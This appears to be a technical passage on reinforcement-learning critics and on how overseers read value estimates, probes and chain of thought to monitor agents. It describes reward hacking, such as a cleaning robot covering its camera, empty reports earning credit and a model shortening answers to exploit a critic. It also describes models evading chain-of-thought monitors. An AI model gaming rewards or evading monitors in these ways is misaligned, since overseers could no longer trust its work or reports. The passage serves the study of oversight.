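An overseer can calibrate a critic by measuring the gaps between its estimates and the observed returns, then adding a margin that covers 95% of them. But the 95% is an average over all situations. If the floor is wet on 5% of days, the margin could fail on every one of those days and still meet the target. The guarantee also requires new situations to be exchangeable with those used for calibration, which may not hold if the policy changes or an opponent chooses the situations. A margin calibrated on KataGo's self-play games would have given no guarantee against the ring attack.

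Some methods calculate an error margin that grows where data is scarce. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, use one to build a shield for an environment whose probabilities are unknown. They assume that those probabilities are a linear function of known features φ of the state and action. The margin is proportional to

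σ = √(φᵀV⁻¹φ)

where V is a matrix that accumulates the features of the recorded steps. In the simplest case, where each feature stands for one separate action, σ = 1/√(n + 1) after n trials of that action. It is 1 for an action the robot has never tried and 0.1 after 99 trials. Calculating safety from the pessimistic end of the margin keeps a high raw estimate from being enough to let an untried action through.

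The features have to include whatever makes the situation dangerous, such as how wet the floor is. The guarantee also assumes an independent dataset for each step the shield looks ahead. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that it doesn't automatically hold when a robot uses the same data to find the safe region and to keep updating the shield, as a robot that learns on the job probably would.

### Acting on a flagged estimate

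A flag means that the risk estimate is unreliable, and the true risk may be high or low. The overseer should stop using the estimate to permit actions and instead use the upper end of its error margin, if a valid one exists. Otherwise, the robot needs a fallback whose safety doesn't depend on the flagged critic. At the loading bay, this could be the long route, which is well covered in the training data. But on a wet morning the long route may be wet too, so its estimate of 0.01 is just as doubtful, and it is better for the robot to wait and call a person.

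The detector can be more sensitive when the fallback sacrifices less reward. If 35% of safe trips trigger a false alarm, sending the robot the long way reduces reward by an average of 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 per safe trip, while cancelling the delivery reduces it by 0.35 × 10 = 3.5.

Some agents have no safe fallback. The Go program KataGo must move on its turn, so when its value estimate for a position is doubtful, it can only search further. Against the new ring attack, searching 16 times as many positions cut the December 2023 network's loss rate from 65% to 27%.

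Afterwards, the overseer should find out what would have happened, in a simulator or under supervision, and add the result to the critic's training data. The new critic then needs a fresh calibration and tests on hazards it hasn't trained on. KataGo's developers added examples of the ring and gift attacks to its training in February 2024, but Tseng and colleagues still found another version of the ring that beat the May 2024 network in most games.

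## Training without a value function: what is removed and which errors go with it

Many language models are trained without a critic. A critic's errors therefore can't affect their training or mislead an overseer, but the overseer also has no value estimates to read.

### Three ways to lose the critic

A deployed agent may run without a critic for three reasons. The developers may never have trained one. They may have trained one and left it out of the finished system, which is normal for actor-critic methods. Or they may have trained one that needs information that is unavailable after deployment. For example, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) trains language models on mathematics problems with a critic that can also read the correct answer. A user with a new problem can't supply that answer, so the critic can't run as it did in training.

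| What the developers do | Estimates during training | Estimates during use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never train a critic | No | No |
| Train a critic, then discard it | Yes | Only if someone keeps the critic running |
| Train a critic on extra information | Yes | Only if someone retrains the critic without that information |

Oversight during use suffers in all three cases, but oversight during training suffers only if the developers never train a critic.

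In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) call a critic with extra information a privileged value function. They credit the idea to robotics, where engineers have trained robots to act on camera images while the critic read the full state of the simulator. For instance, the delivery robot's critic could read how slippery each stair is, even if the real robot had no sensor for it.

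### Group-relative policy optimisation

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a language model without a critic. One update goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt.
2. A verifier, or another source of reward, gives each response i a reward rᵢ.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group to calculate an advantage.
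4. It makes every token in a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, within a limit on how far one update can go.

The advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ

where r̄ is the mean reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1.

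Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If the second response takes ten correct steps and then makes a mistake, training discourages all eleven steps equally. Training should still encourage correct steps on average, because they appear more often in successful responses, but this takes many responses. If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

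The group mean is a rough value estimate, because it estimates the model's chance of solving that problem. An overseer could collect these means during training to see which problems the model can solve. But they are available only after the responses are complete, and they don't estimate the value of partial responses or new prompts. They are also noisy. Venkatraman and colleagues consider a problem that the model solves half the time, and use the average reward of the other responses in the group as the estimate. The standard error of this estimate is 0.19 for a group of 8 and 0.13 for a group of 16.

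Dividing by σ removes the scale of the rewards. Four deliveries that earn 10, 7, 7 and 10 get advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1, and so do four that earn 7.01, 7, 7 and 7.01. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared the two methods on simulated control tasks and found almost no difference, except in one version of a pole swing-up task. In that version, some groups had standard deviations hundreds of times larger than others. Ordinary GRPO gave groups with almost identical rewards as much weight as the most informative groups, and it performed worse than Dr. GRPO.

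### Why developers dropped the critic

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard PPO system for language models as four large networks: the policy, the critic, a reward model and a frozen reference copy of the policy. The critic doubles the training computation and takes up a lot of memory. Besta and colleagues say that developers often prefer GRPO largely because it saves this memory and simplifies training at scale. In Venkatraman and colleagues' experiments, GRPO used two to four machines, and the critic required two more with eight graphics processors each.

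Developers also considered critics unreliable. According to Wei and colleagues, most of the open-source community abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, performed well with GRPO.

The critics' poor reputation may come partly from the setting of one PPO parameter, λ. PPO usually calculates advantages by blending the final reward with the critic's estimates for later states, and λ controls the blend. For a token n steps from the end, the final reward has a weight of about λⁿ. With λ = 0.95 and a response of 8,192 tokens, the weight at the first token is about 10⁻¹⁸², so the training signal for early tokens effectively comes only from the critic's estimates. Venkatraman and colleagues note that the DeepSeek-R1 report compared only λ = 0.95 with λ = 1. In their own test, λ = 0.999888, which keeps about 40% of the weight at the first token, gave clearly higher rewards than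 λ = 1.

### Errors that disappear

GRPO has no bootstrapping bias, because its advantages are computed only from observed rewards. PPO's advantages can also include the critic's value estimates for later states, and errors in those estimates can push the policy in the wrong direction.

Developers can also avoid this bias without removing the critic. With λ = 1, PPO subtracts the critic's estimate from the final reward, and a wrong estimate adds noise but no bias. Suppose the delivery robot chooses its route by tossing a coin and the critic outputs 20 instead of the correct 8.5. The advantages are then −10 for the short route and −13 for the long one. Training discourages both routes, but the long one more, so on average the robot shifts towards choosing the short route exactly as it would with a correct critic.

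Removing the critic also removes value estimates that can be wrong in unfamiliar situations or lag behind a changing policy. The policy can't learn to exploit a critic's errors, as one language model did when it shortened its answers to get higher values from a frozen critic. Developers don't have to pretrain, tune and update a second network.

### Errors that remain

GRPO reinforces the responses that the verifier rewards, including those it rewards by mistake. Wei and colleagues excluded one task from a test set because its input data were missing and an empty report could receive full credit. If such a task appeared in training, and a group of four responses contained one empty report and three failed honest attempts, the empty report would get an advantage of +1.73 and each honest attempt would get −0.58. A critic would not prevent this, because it would learn to assign a high value to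 empty reports.

The cleaning robot has the same problem. If it cleans the room in two sessions and covers the camera in two others, all four returns are 9 and all four advantages are 0, so training doesn't discourage covering the camera. If covering took slightly less effort and earned 9.1, those two sessions would get an advantage of +1 and the two cleaning sessions would get −1.

The policy can still fail in unfamiliar situations. In CoinRun's training levels, running to the wall and running to the coin earned the same reward, so comparing rewards within a group could not have distinguished the two goals. Removing the critic would have eliminated its misleading estimates, but the agent could still have learned to run past the coin.

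Sampling noise also remains and usually gets worse, since the critic's main purpose was to reduce it. Developers can compensate by collecting more responses for each update.

### Critics that miss changes within a response

How much an overseer loses depends partly on how good the discarded critics were. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a PPO critic's estimates follow the true value within a single response. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems. They then cut each of 64 responses at 19 points and had the model finish each partial response at least 128 times, and up to 256 times if the success rate was still uncertain by more than 4 percentage points. The share of correct endings gave a good estimate of the true value at each point.

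The true value often changed sharply between neighbouring points while the critic's estimate hardly moved, or sometimes moved in the wrong direction. As training went on, the critic got better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones, but its estimates varied less within each response. Li and colleagues call this value flattening.

Such a critic could help an overseer decide which finished answers to check. It would be much less useful as an alarm, because its estimate may not fall when the model makes a mistake.

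Li and colleagues suggest two causes. The critic learns to predict the final reward R from every position in the response, so its target is the same at each of the T positions. If vₜ is the estimate at position t and v̄ is the average estimate, the critic's average squared error is

(1/T) Σ(vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ(vₜ − v̄)²

The last term penalises any variation within the response. For a correct response with R = 1, estimates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have an error of 0.31, while a constant 0.5 has an error of 0.25. Over enough successful and failed responses, the true values would still have the lowest error, so this penalty can't be the whole explanation. But a language model rarely produces the same partial response twice, so the critic has little data to average for each one.

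The other suggested cause is that neighbouring positions differ by only one token, so they produce similar updates to the critic, which tend to make its estimates similar. Li and colleagues also found flattening in a game where an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice. When they enlarged the lake without changing the training settings, the critic's estimates became smoother and less accurate.

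Their remedy trains the critic at only three positions, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through a response, with one more near the end of long responses. This reduced the critic's error at those three positions by 36%, 11% and 21%. The resulting policies also did better. These are their average scores, in per cent, after training on mathematics:

| Model size and test | PPO | GRPO | PPO with sparse critic training |
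| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion parameters, mathematics | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| 4 billion parameters, other reasoning | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| 8 billion parameters, mathematics | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| 8 billion parameters, other reasoning | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

Ordinary PPO did worse than GRPO in three of the four comparisons, which fits the view that developers lost little by dropping a flat critic. The remedy's success depends on its settings. With three random positions, the smaller model scored 36.6% on mathematics, slightly below ordinary PPO, and with 16 or more positions most of the gain disappeared.

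### Critics that reason before giving a number

An ordinary critic estimates value in a single pass through the network. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that this may be too little computation. A single pass allows a fixed number of sequential steps, while some value functions probably need more steps as the problem grows. If so, larger networks of the same kind would help little.

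To test this, they trained ordinary critics with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters to estimate the values of one fixed language model, using ten different random seeds for each size. The average error was similar at every size but varied sharply between seeds.

Their alternative is a generative critic, a language model that writes out its reasoning about a partial solution and then scores the chance of success from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the size and average success rate of the model it is judging. This critic made smaller errors at every size and improved as it got larger. General ability alone was not enough, since GPT-5, given the same kind of prompt but no special training, had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for a trained critic with 8 billion parameters.

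Shan and colleagues also asked the critics to pick the best of several possible next steps:

| Number of candidates | Guessing | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

The ordinary critic did only modestly better than guessing, which is further evidence that standard critics give an overseer little information about individual steps. The generative critic had a larger advantage on unfamiliar material, reducing the mean squared error by 49% on general science questions, compared with 20% on problems like those in its training data.

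Policies trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.4% for an ordinary critic and 50.2% for GRPO. The gain is small, and the method takes about 2.1 times as much compute per update as PPO. But the critic has an advantage for oversight: it doesn't need the correct answer, so it could keep running after deployment. In one example, its estimate dropped from 0.6 to 0.1 when the model wrongly dismissed a valid solution, though one example doesn't show how often it would catch such a mistake.

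### A more stable way to train critics

Qi and colleagues looked for the causes of instability in critic training. They trained a small model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, so a sound method should have reached a success rate of nearly 100%. Standard PPO improved at first and then collapsed.

Changing how PPO limits its updates fixed the collapse with λ = 1, but training became unstable again with λ = 0.99, which gives the critic's estimates more influence. The critic was predicting values outside the range from 0 to 1, although every reward was either 0 or 1. Qi and colleagues corrected this by passing the network's raw output z through the formula

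V = ½ + arctan(z)/π

A raw output of 0 becomes 0.5, and a raw output of 10 becomes 0.97. They also trained the critic on final rewards instead of bootstrapped targets, and stopped rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size. A policy's advantages should shrink as it approaches its best performance, and rescaling them then turns the remaining noise into large updates.

They also found a problem with a common measure of a critic's quality. Explained variance is

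1 − Var(target − estimate)/Var(target)

and equals 1 for perfect predictions. With bootstrapped targets it rose almost to 1 while training remained unstable, because those targets contain the critic's own earlier estimates. An overseer should therefore calculate it from observed rewards.

On a larger set of about 40,000 problems, the improved method outperformed both GRPO without the division by σ and an earlier critic-based method. With two larger models, it did better than the group method on one and about as well on the other. Both methods used the same total number of responses, but the improved method sampled one per prompt and the group method sampled 16. The comparison doesn't count the critic's extra computation and memory.

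### Critics that can see the answer

A critic's task is much easier if it is given the answer. To evaluate a half-finished Sudoku, an ordinary critic has to determine whether the remaining squares can still be filled correctly, while a critic with the solution only has to compare the two grids.

Giving the critic this extra information doesn't bias training with λ = 1 as long as the information doesn't depend on the token being evaluated. The correct answer meets this condition because it was fixed before the model began to write. The response's own final reward doesn't, because it depends on the tokens in the response. A critic given that reward would predict it exactly, so every advantage would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing.

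Venkatraman and colleagues tested privileged critics in four experiments on a 4-billion-parameter model, with two or three training runs per method. Two experiments used the same mixture of reasoning puzzles, one with a single response per prompt and the other with groups of eight, and the critic received the correct answer in both. In Sudoku, it received the solved grid. In a task of predicting programs' inputs and outputs, it received the other responses in the group and their rewards. The privileged critic led to the highest training rewards in every experiment, and its improvement over an ordinary critic was largest in Sudoku. The ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group mean on the programming task and clearly worse on Sudoku.

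They also combined an ordinary critic with the group mean. Their method, TETHER, subtracts from the reward

(1 − ρ) · (mean reward of the other responses) + ρ · V

and adjusts ρ to whatever would have predicted recent rewards best. It starts at 0, so an untrained critic can't do much damage. TETHER did better than the ordinary critic on all four tasks in a second set of experiments, although it still did worse than the group mean on Sudoku. An overseer could use ρ as a running measure of how much the critic adds to the group mean. But it doesn't indicate whether the critic has helped the policy. In Sudoku, ρ rose higher than in any other task, even though training with the critic alone went badly, possibly because the critic was poor early on.

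The accuracy of a privileged critic is a poor guide to the accuracy an overseer could get during use. In Wei and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a critic given the correct answer and a worked solution explained 97% of the variance in rewards at the last token of a response, while a critic without them explained 53%. Near the start of a response, the two were almost equally accurate.

Policies trained with the two critics scored within 0.3 percentage points of each other on average across five mathematics tests. For short mathematics problems, developers could therefore train a critic that an overseer can keep using, with almost no loss in the policy's performance. The Sudoku results suggest that the loss would be larger for longer tasks.

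### When a critic is worth its cost

Wei and colleagues point out that comparisons of critics with GRPO typically use a single batch size (the number of responses or episodes in each update). They varied the batch size in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The tasks were simulated control, short mathematics problems and long computer tasks in which a model types commands into a terminal for up to 64 turns.

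They explain the results by how closely each update points in the direction that would improve the policy fastest. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the expected closeness is about

c/√(1 + ν/B)

Here B is the batch size, ν measures the noise and c is the closeness that an unlimited batch would reach. Bootstrapping from a critic usually lowers ν, but errors in the critic also lower c. Suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000, and PPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 1,000. With a batch of 1,000, the closeness is 0.64 for PPO and 0.45 for GRPO. With a batch of 100,000, it is 0.90 for PPO and 0.98 for GRPO. The two are equal at a batch size of about 11,800.

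Longer tasks increase the noise. On a simulated running robot, GRPO's measured ν rose from 144 with 5-step episodes to 4,032 with 200-step episodes.

The language models followed the predicted pattern. The table shows average test scores in per cent. The three PPO columns differ in how much weight the final reward has at the first token of a long response, so the first of them relies most on the critic:

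| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, almost 0% | PPO, 14% | PPO, 51% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

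PPO did better than GRPO with small batches, and GRPO caught up at large batch sizes. In mathematics, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on the critic. But on the running robot with 200-step episodes, two of the three PPO versions still led at the largest batch size, 65,536 episodes per update. The terminal results come from one training run per setting, so the smaller differences there could be due to chance.

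The critic saved computation when batches were small. On the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 while using 91 processor-hours instead of 342. Those figures exclude about 50 processor-hours of critic pretraining, which several runs shared. With a batch of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29% less computation, so a developer who can run large batches has little reason to train a critic for performance alone.

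Longer tasks could give developers more reason to use critics. Generating responses already took about 80% of GRPO's computation on the terminal tasks, and the more computation each attempt takes, the more important it is to learn from that attempt. But critics adopted for this reason may be of no use to an overseer after deployment, because they may depend on information that is available only in training. The terminal critics took as input the hidden tests that graded each task, and the mathematics critics in the table took the correct answers.

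## Reading what an agent expects when it has no critic

Suppose a language model works through a problem in four steps and gets it wrong. A critic's estimates after each step might have been 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, and the drop from 0.9 to 0.2 would place the error at the third step. Without a critic, the overseer has only the final reward of 0, which is the same reward an attempt that was hopeless from the start, with estimates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, would receive.

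In PPO training for language models, the estimates often come from a value head, an extra output attached to the language model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the head predicts future reward including penalties, such as the one for drifting away from a reference model, so an estimate of 0.5 may not mean exactly a 50% chance of success. Value flattening also makes the steps less clear in practice. A drop shows only where success became unlikely for this model, so the third step could be a correct move towards a method that the model can't finish.

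Without a critic, an overseer can't read its value estimates. But the language model's activations may still contain information about how likely the model is to succeed, and a value probe, a small model trained on those activations, might recover that information.

### Why a policy might encode value anyway

One reason to expect this comes from an idealised kind of reinforcement learning that pays the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random. If τ (tau) sets the size of the bonus, the best policy satisfies

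log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ

Here Q and V are "soft" values, which include future bonuses as well as rewards. With τ = 3, the delivery robot would take the short route, worth 10, on 73% of runs and the long route, worth 7, on 27%. Its soft value at the start would be 10.94, and log 0.73 ≈ (10 − 10.94)/3. A policy that chooses this well has in some sense taken the values into account.

The equation doesn't show that V itself is stored anywhere. If the two routes were worth 1 and −2, the robot would still choose the short one 73% of the time, because the probabilities depend only on the gap between the values. An overseer who wants to know whether a run is going well needs the values themselves, not just the gap between them.

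The soft value is also the wrong number for a fallible model. When a language model writes a token, the next state is simply the old text plus that token. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, Q(s, a) equals V at the next state, and the equation becomes

V(next state) − V(s) = τ log π(a|s)

A log probability is never positive, so the soft value cannot rise during a response, although the real chance of success can, as it did from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example. Language models are also not optimal and learn much of their behaviour by imitating text. The relation is therefore a reason to look for value information, but only experiments can establish whether it is there.

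### Value neurons

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained value probes on several open language models with up to 14 billion parameters, without changing the models themselves. Each probe is a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. Its input is the hidden state of one layer of the language model, meaning the numbers that layer outputs at a given token. The probe's training target at each token is based on its own prediction at the next token. At the last token, the target is the reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

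They then tested how few of the numbers in the hidden state, which they call neurons, the probe needs. For each neuron, they added up the sizes of the weights connecting it to the probe, then removed the neurons with the smallest totals. The AUROC hardly fell even when less than 1% of the neurons remained. They call the remaining neurons value neurons.

The probe's accuracy depends on when the overseer takes the reading. Before the model had written anything, the average AUROC was 0.67 across four models and two question sets. At the last token of the response, on a different set of mathematics problems, it was mostly above 0.8. The early figure is only a little better than the 0.62 that Xu and colleagues got from question length alone, and for one small model on mathematics, question length scored higher than the probe, 0.77 to 0.71. The probe's results also use the best-performing level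 of pruning, which probably inflates them slightly.

The value neurons don't come from a critic. Xu and colleagues compared a base model with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. With 99% of neurons removed, the base model's value neurons overlapped with those of either trained version by about 0.28, compared with 0.005 expected by chance. This measure is the number of shared neurons divided by the number in at least one set. Some of this information therefore exists before reinforcement learning begins, but because the sets are of equal size, they share only about 44% of their neurons.

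### What happens when the value neurons are set to zero

A probe can find information that the language model never uses. To test for use, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero and measured accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They repeated this for layers 2 to 5 of a model with 7 billion parameters, and compared the results with other ways of choosing 1% of the neurons:

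| Neurons set to zero | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons chosen by a probe for predicting the next token | 76.4% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Neurons ranked highest by Wanda, a pruning method | 65.8% |

Accuracy after the intervention varied by layer, from 37.0% for layer 2 to 1.2% for layer 5. In layer 2, the same intervention cut accuracy on simpler mathematics problems from 93.0% to 52.8%, but changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points. Xu and colleagues think this suggests that the neurons may be specifically related to reward.

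They describe the evidence as preliminary. Probes trained on different responses might select different neurons, and the selected neurons might overlap with those that have unusually large activations, which could make them important for reasons unrelated to value. However, zeroing several known kinds of outlier neuron in layer 2 lowered scores much less. The largest drop across three tests was 11.4 points, on a test where zeroing the value neurons lowered the score by 40.2 points.

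*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) finds small sets of "keystone" neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse on every benchmark tested. In one model, removing neurons at random has the same effect only when nearly 10% of them are removed, and removing the neurons with the largest weights doesn't cause the collapse. A large drop in accuracy, even with good controls, is therefore weak evidence about what the removed neurons represent.

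The factual-recall result helps rule out a general collapse, but answer length could explain part of that result. If the damage gave the model a 0.5% chance of making an error at each token, a 10-token factual answer would be error-free 95% of the time and a 300-token solution only 22% of the time.

Setting neurons to zero can also mislead, because zero may be far from any value they normally take. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that zeroing one component of a model cut a feature's activity by 57%, while replacing the component's output with its average raised that activity by 7%. Repeating the value-neuron test with average activations would be a useful check.

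The claim that the information sits in a few particular neurons needs separate evidence. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined neurons that earlier work had linked to false answers, and found that they came from groups of highly correlated neurons and that the selection was only moderately stable when the data changed. A probe can pick one neuron from such a group and discard the rest, even though any of them would have worked. This arbitrary selection matters more to an overseer who plans to edit the neurons than to one who only wants a forecast.

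### Dopamine neurons and single steps

A forecast at the start or end of a response doesn't locate the error at the third step. To find it, Xu and colleagues trained another probe to predict the change in expected reward over each paragraph. They call the few neurons the probe depends on dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards.

The training labels came from rollouts, which are new continuations the model writes from a given point. The share of correct continuations estimates the value at that point, and the difference in value between two neighbouring points is the temporal-difference error. In the four-step example, the errors after the first step are +0.4, −0.7 and −0.2. The probe was trained and tested only on changes larger than 0.3 in either direction, so the −0.2 would have been left out.

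Even on these large changes, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the labels averaged only 0.28 across the layers of one model (1 would be a perfect ranking). Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 reduced the correlation to 0.15. Xu and colleagues show examples in which one neuron's activity peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. The low correlation suggests that such clear cases are not typical.

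The probe was still useful for choosing between steps. At the end of each paragraph, each model wrote four continuations and kept the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3%, versus 66.1% with random choice. Another method applied the soft-optimal idea directly, scoring each step by how much reinforcement learning had changed its log probability. It reached only 63.5%, so in this test the policy's probabilities were a poor substitute for a value estimate.

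A weak signal can help with ranking because slightly better choices at each paragraph add up, but an alarm needs a reliable reading of a single step. The probe's inputs also have to be rescaled using the average and spread of each neuron's activations over the whole response, and a live monitor would have to estimate both from the part written so far.

### A direction for being on the right track

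Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a similar signal without training a probe on correct and incorrect answers. They generated 300 conversations in which a model has to rewrite paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and a user replies +1 or −1. Once the model had worked out the criterion, they took its next paragraph and subtracted the average activations before the point where it met the criterion from the average after that point. This gave them a direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. The reading at any token is how closely the model's activations align with that direction.

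The reading distinguished tokens before success from tokens after it with an AUROC above 0.95, on criteria not used to construct the direction. It also carried over to other tasks. On competition mathematics, it fell sharply just before the model wrote words such as "Wait" and changed course. On programming problems, it was higher on average for correct code than for buggy code.

They then added or subtracted the direction while the model was working. Adding it made the model backtrack less and report more confidence in its partial solutions, and subtracting it had the opposite effects. This is better evidence that the model uses the direction than zeroing neurons is. Damage would only make performance worse, but here the behaviour changed both ways, as the interpretation predicts.

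However, much of this evidence concerns the model's confidence, which can be wrong. The reading distinguished confident from unconfident answers with an AUROC above 0.75 before the model answered a question about whether its solution was correct. An overseer would also need to know how often a high reading accompanies a wrong solution. Jiang and colleagues add that such a direction can reasonably be constructed in many ways, and that theirs may include quirks of the guessing game.

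These studies suggest that a model without a critic can still have an internal estimate of success, but they don't show that the estimate is precise enough to replace step-by-step readings.

### The cost and failure modes of other substitutes

An overseer could also get a reading from several other sources, which differ in cost and in how they fail:

| Source of the reading | Extra cost | Typical failure |
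| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh rollouts | Many complete continuations for each reading | Needs a resettable environment and a reliable verifier |
| Separately trained critic | A second large network | Uninformative early in a run, outdated after the policy changes |
| Value probe | Very small once trained | May track the difficulty of the question instead of the progress of the attempt |
| Progress probe | Very small once trained | Misses failures that don't slow the robot down |
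| Stated confidence | One short answer | Often unrelated to success |
| Written reasoning | A monitor has to read it | May omit what matters |

Fresh rollouts come closest to the definition of value because they measure how often the current policy succeeds from a given state. If the true chance of success is 0.5, eight rollouts give a standard error of 0.18 and a hundred give 0.05. Eight at each point would usually be enough to notice a drop from 0.9 to 0.2, but an accurate estimate at all four points in the example would take 400 rollouts, a hundred at each. Rollouts are safe for a mathematics problem, but an agent that has already sent an email or rolled onto a staircase can't go back and try again, so the overseer would need a simulator.

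A separately trained critic needs no rollouts at run time, but its early readings may be of little use. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) studies models that produce text by gradually refining noise. The critics in this study were near chance at the first step, informative from about a quarter of the way through, and almost perfect in the last third. This pattern may not hold for models that write one token at a time, though Xu and colleagues' probes also did better at the end of a response than at the start.

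A probe can match a separate critic while using much less compute. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) used linear regression to predict a model's success rate on a prompt from its hidden states and its uncertainty about each token. They tested four models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming, tool use and following instructions. The probe was competitive with a critic as large as the model, and often more accurate. The comparison favours the probe because only the probe had access to a complete response. The probe estimates the model's chance of success on the prompt as a whole, so it couldn't show which step went wrong.

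### Progress probes on robots

For robots, *Progress Probes P²* reads how much of the task remains from the internal activations of π0.5, a vision-language-action model. The training data consist only of successful runs. In a run of T steps, the label at step t is 1 − t/T, which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at completion, and a linear probe learns to predict it. If successful runs take μ steps on average, the alarm score is

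score = predicted share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

A high score means that the robot is behind schedule. Suppose successful runs take 100 steps and the robot gets stuck with 0.4 of the task left. The score is 0 at step 60 and rises to 0.4 by step 100, although the probe's output hasn't changed. The score therefore partly measures elapsed time. If failed runs last longer than successful ones, as they did in *RESCUE*, elapsed time alone will make the monitor look good in a comparison of complete runs.

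The probe takes 0.026 milliseconds per reading, compared with 550 for a large vision-language model that estimates progress from video. In simulation, its AUROC was 0.909 for telling failed runs from successful ones and 0.788 for telling failed moments from successful ones. A detector that also learned from failures scored 0.930 and 0.894. The probe's warnings came late. With false alarms on 5% of successful runs, it had caught none of the failures by a quarter of the way through the episode, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end.

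On a real robot arm, the AUROC for individual moments ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is worse than guessing. Spilled beans take up little of the camera image, and ordinary-looking movements can cause a spill. But a probe trained only on other tasks scored 0.84 on the coffee bean task. Each task had only 20 test runs, so the results for single tasks are probably unstable.

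The probe estimates time remaining and never learns from failures, so its output isn't a value function. It could indicate that a delivery robot is on schedule when the robot is about to fall down the stairs.

### Asking the model

The simplest substitute for a critic is to ask the model how confident it is. Xu and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 1 before solving a problem. The ratings had an average AUROC of 0.52, close to guessing, compared with 0.67 for the value neurons. The results varied widely. For one model on mathematics, stated confidence did as well as the value neurons, at 0.69. For another on science questions, it scored 0.29, which means the model tended to be more confident about the problems it got wrong. These models were small, and larger ones may do better.

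Written reasoning, or chain of thought, can show an overseer how an agent plans to get its reward, which a value estimate does not. A cleaning robot's value estimate is 9 whether it plans to clean the room or cover the camera with a cloth, but a written plan might mention the cloth. This only helps if the reasoning includes the relevant information, and recent evidence from OpenAI on whether it does is discouraging.

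OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. The card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths. Forkast reports that a measure of a model's ability to control its own chain of thought rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

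In its safety overview, OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. This conclusion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and its alignment tests suggest that Astra breaks security and safety rules less readily than GPT-5.6 Sol. The results show that an overseer can rely less on Astra's written reasoning to reveal misbehaviour than on that of earlier models, but they don't show that Astra normally conceals its reasoning.

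Architecture may add to the problem. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which runs activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a token. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies would extend the technique until a model's reasoning steps became completely opaque.

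If more of the computation happens outside the text, readings from activations become more valuable. But someone would have to retest existing probes on looped models, and only people with access to the activations could use them, which for a closed model usually means the developer.

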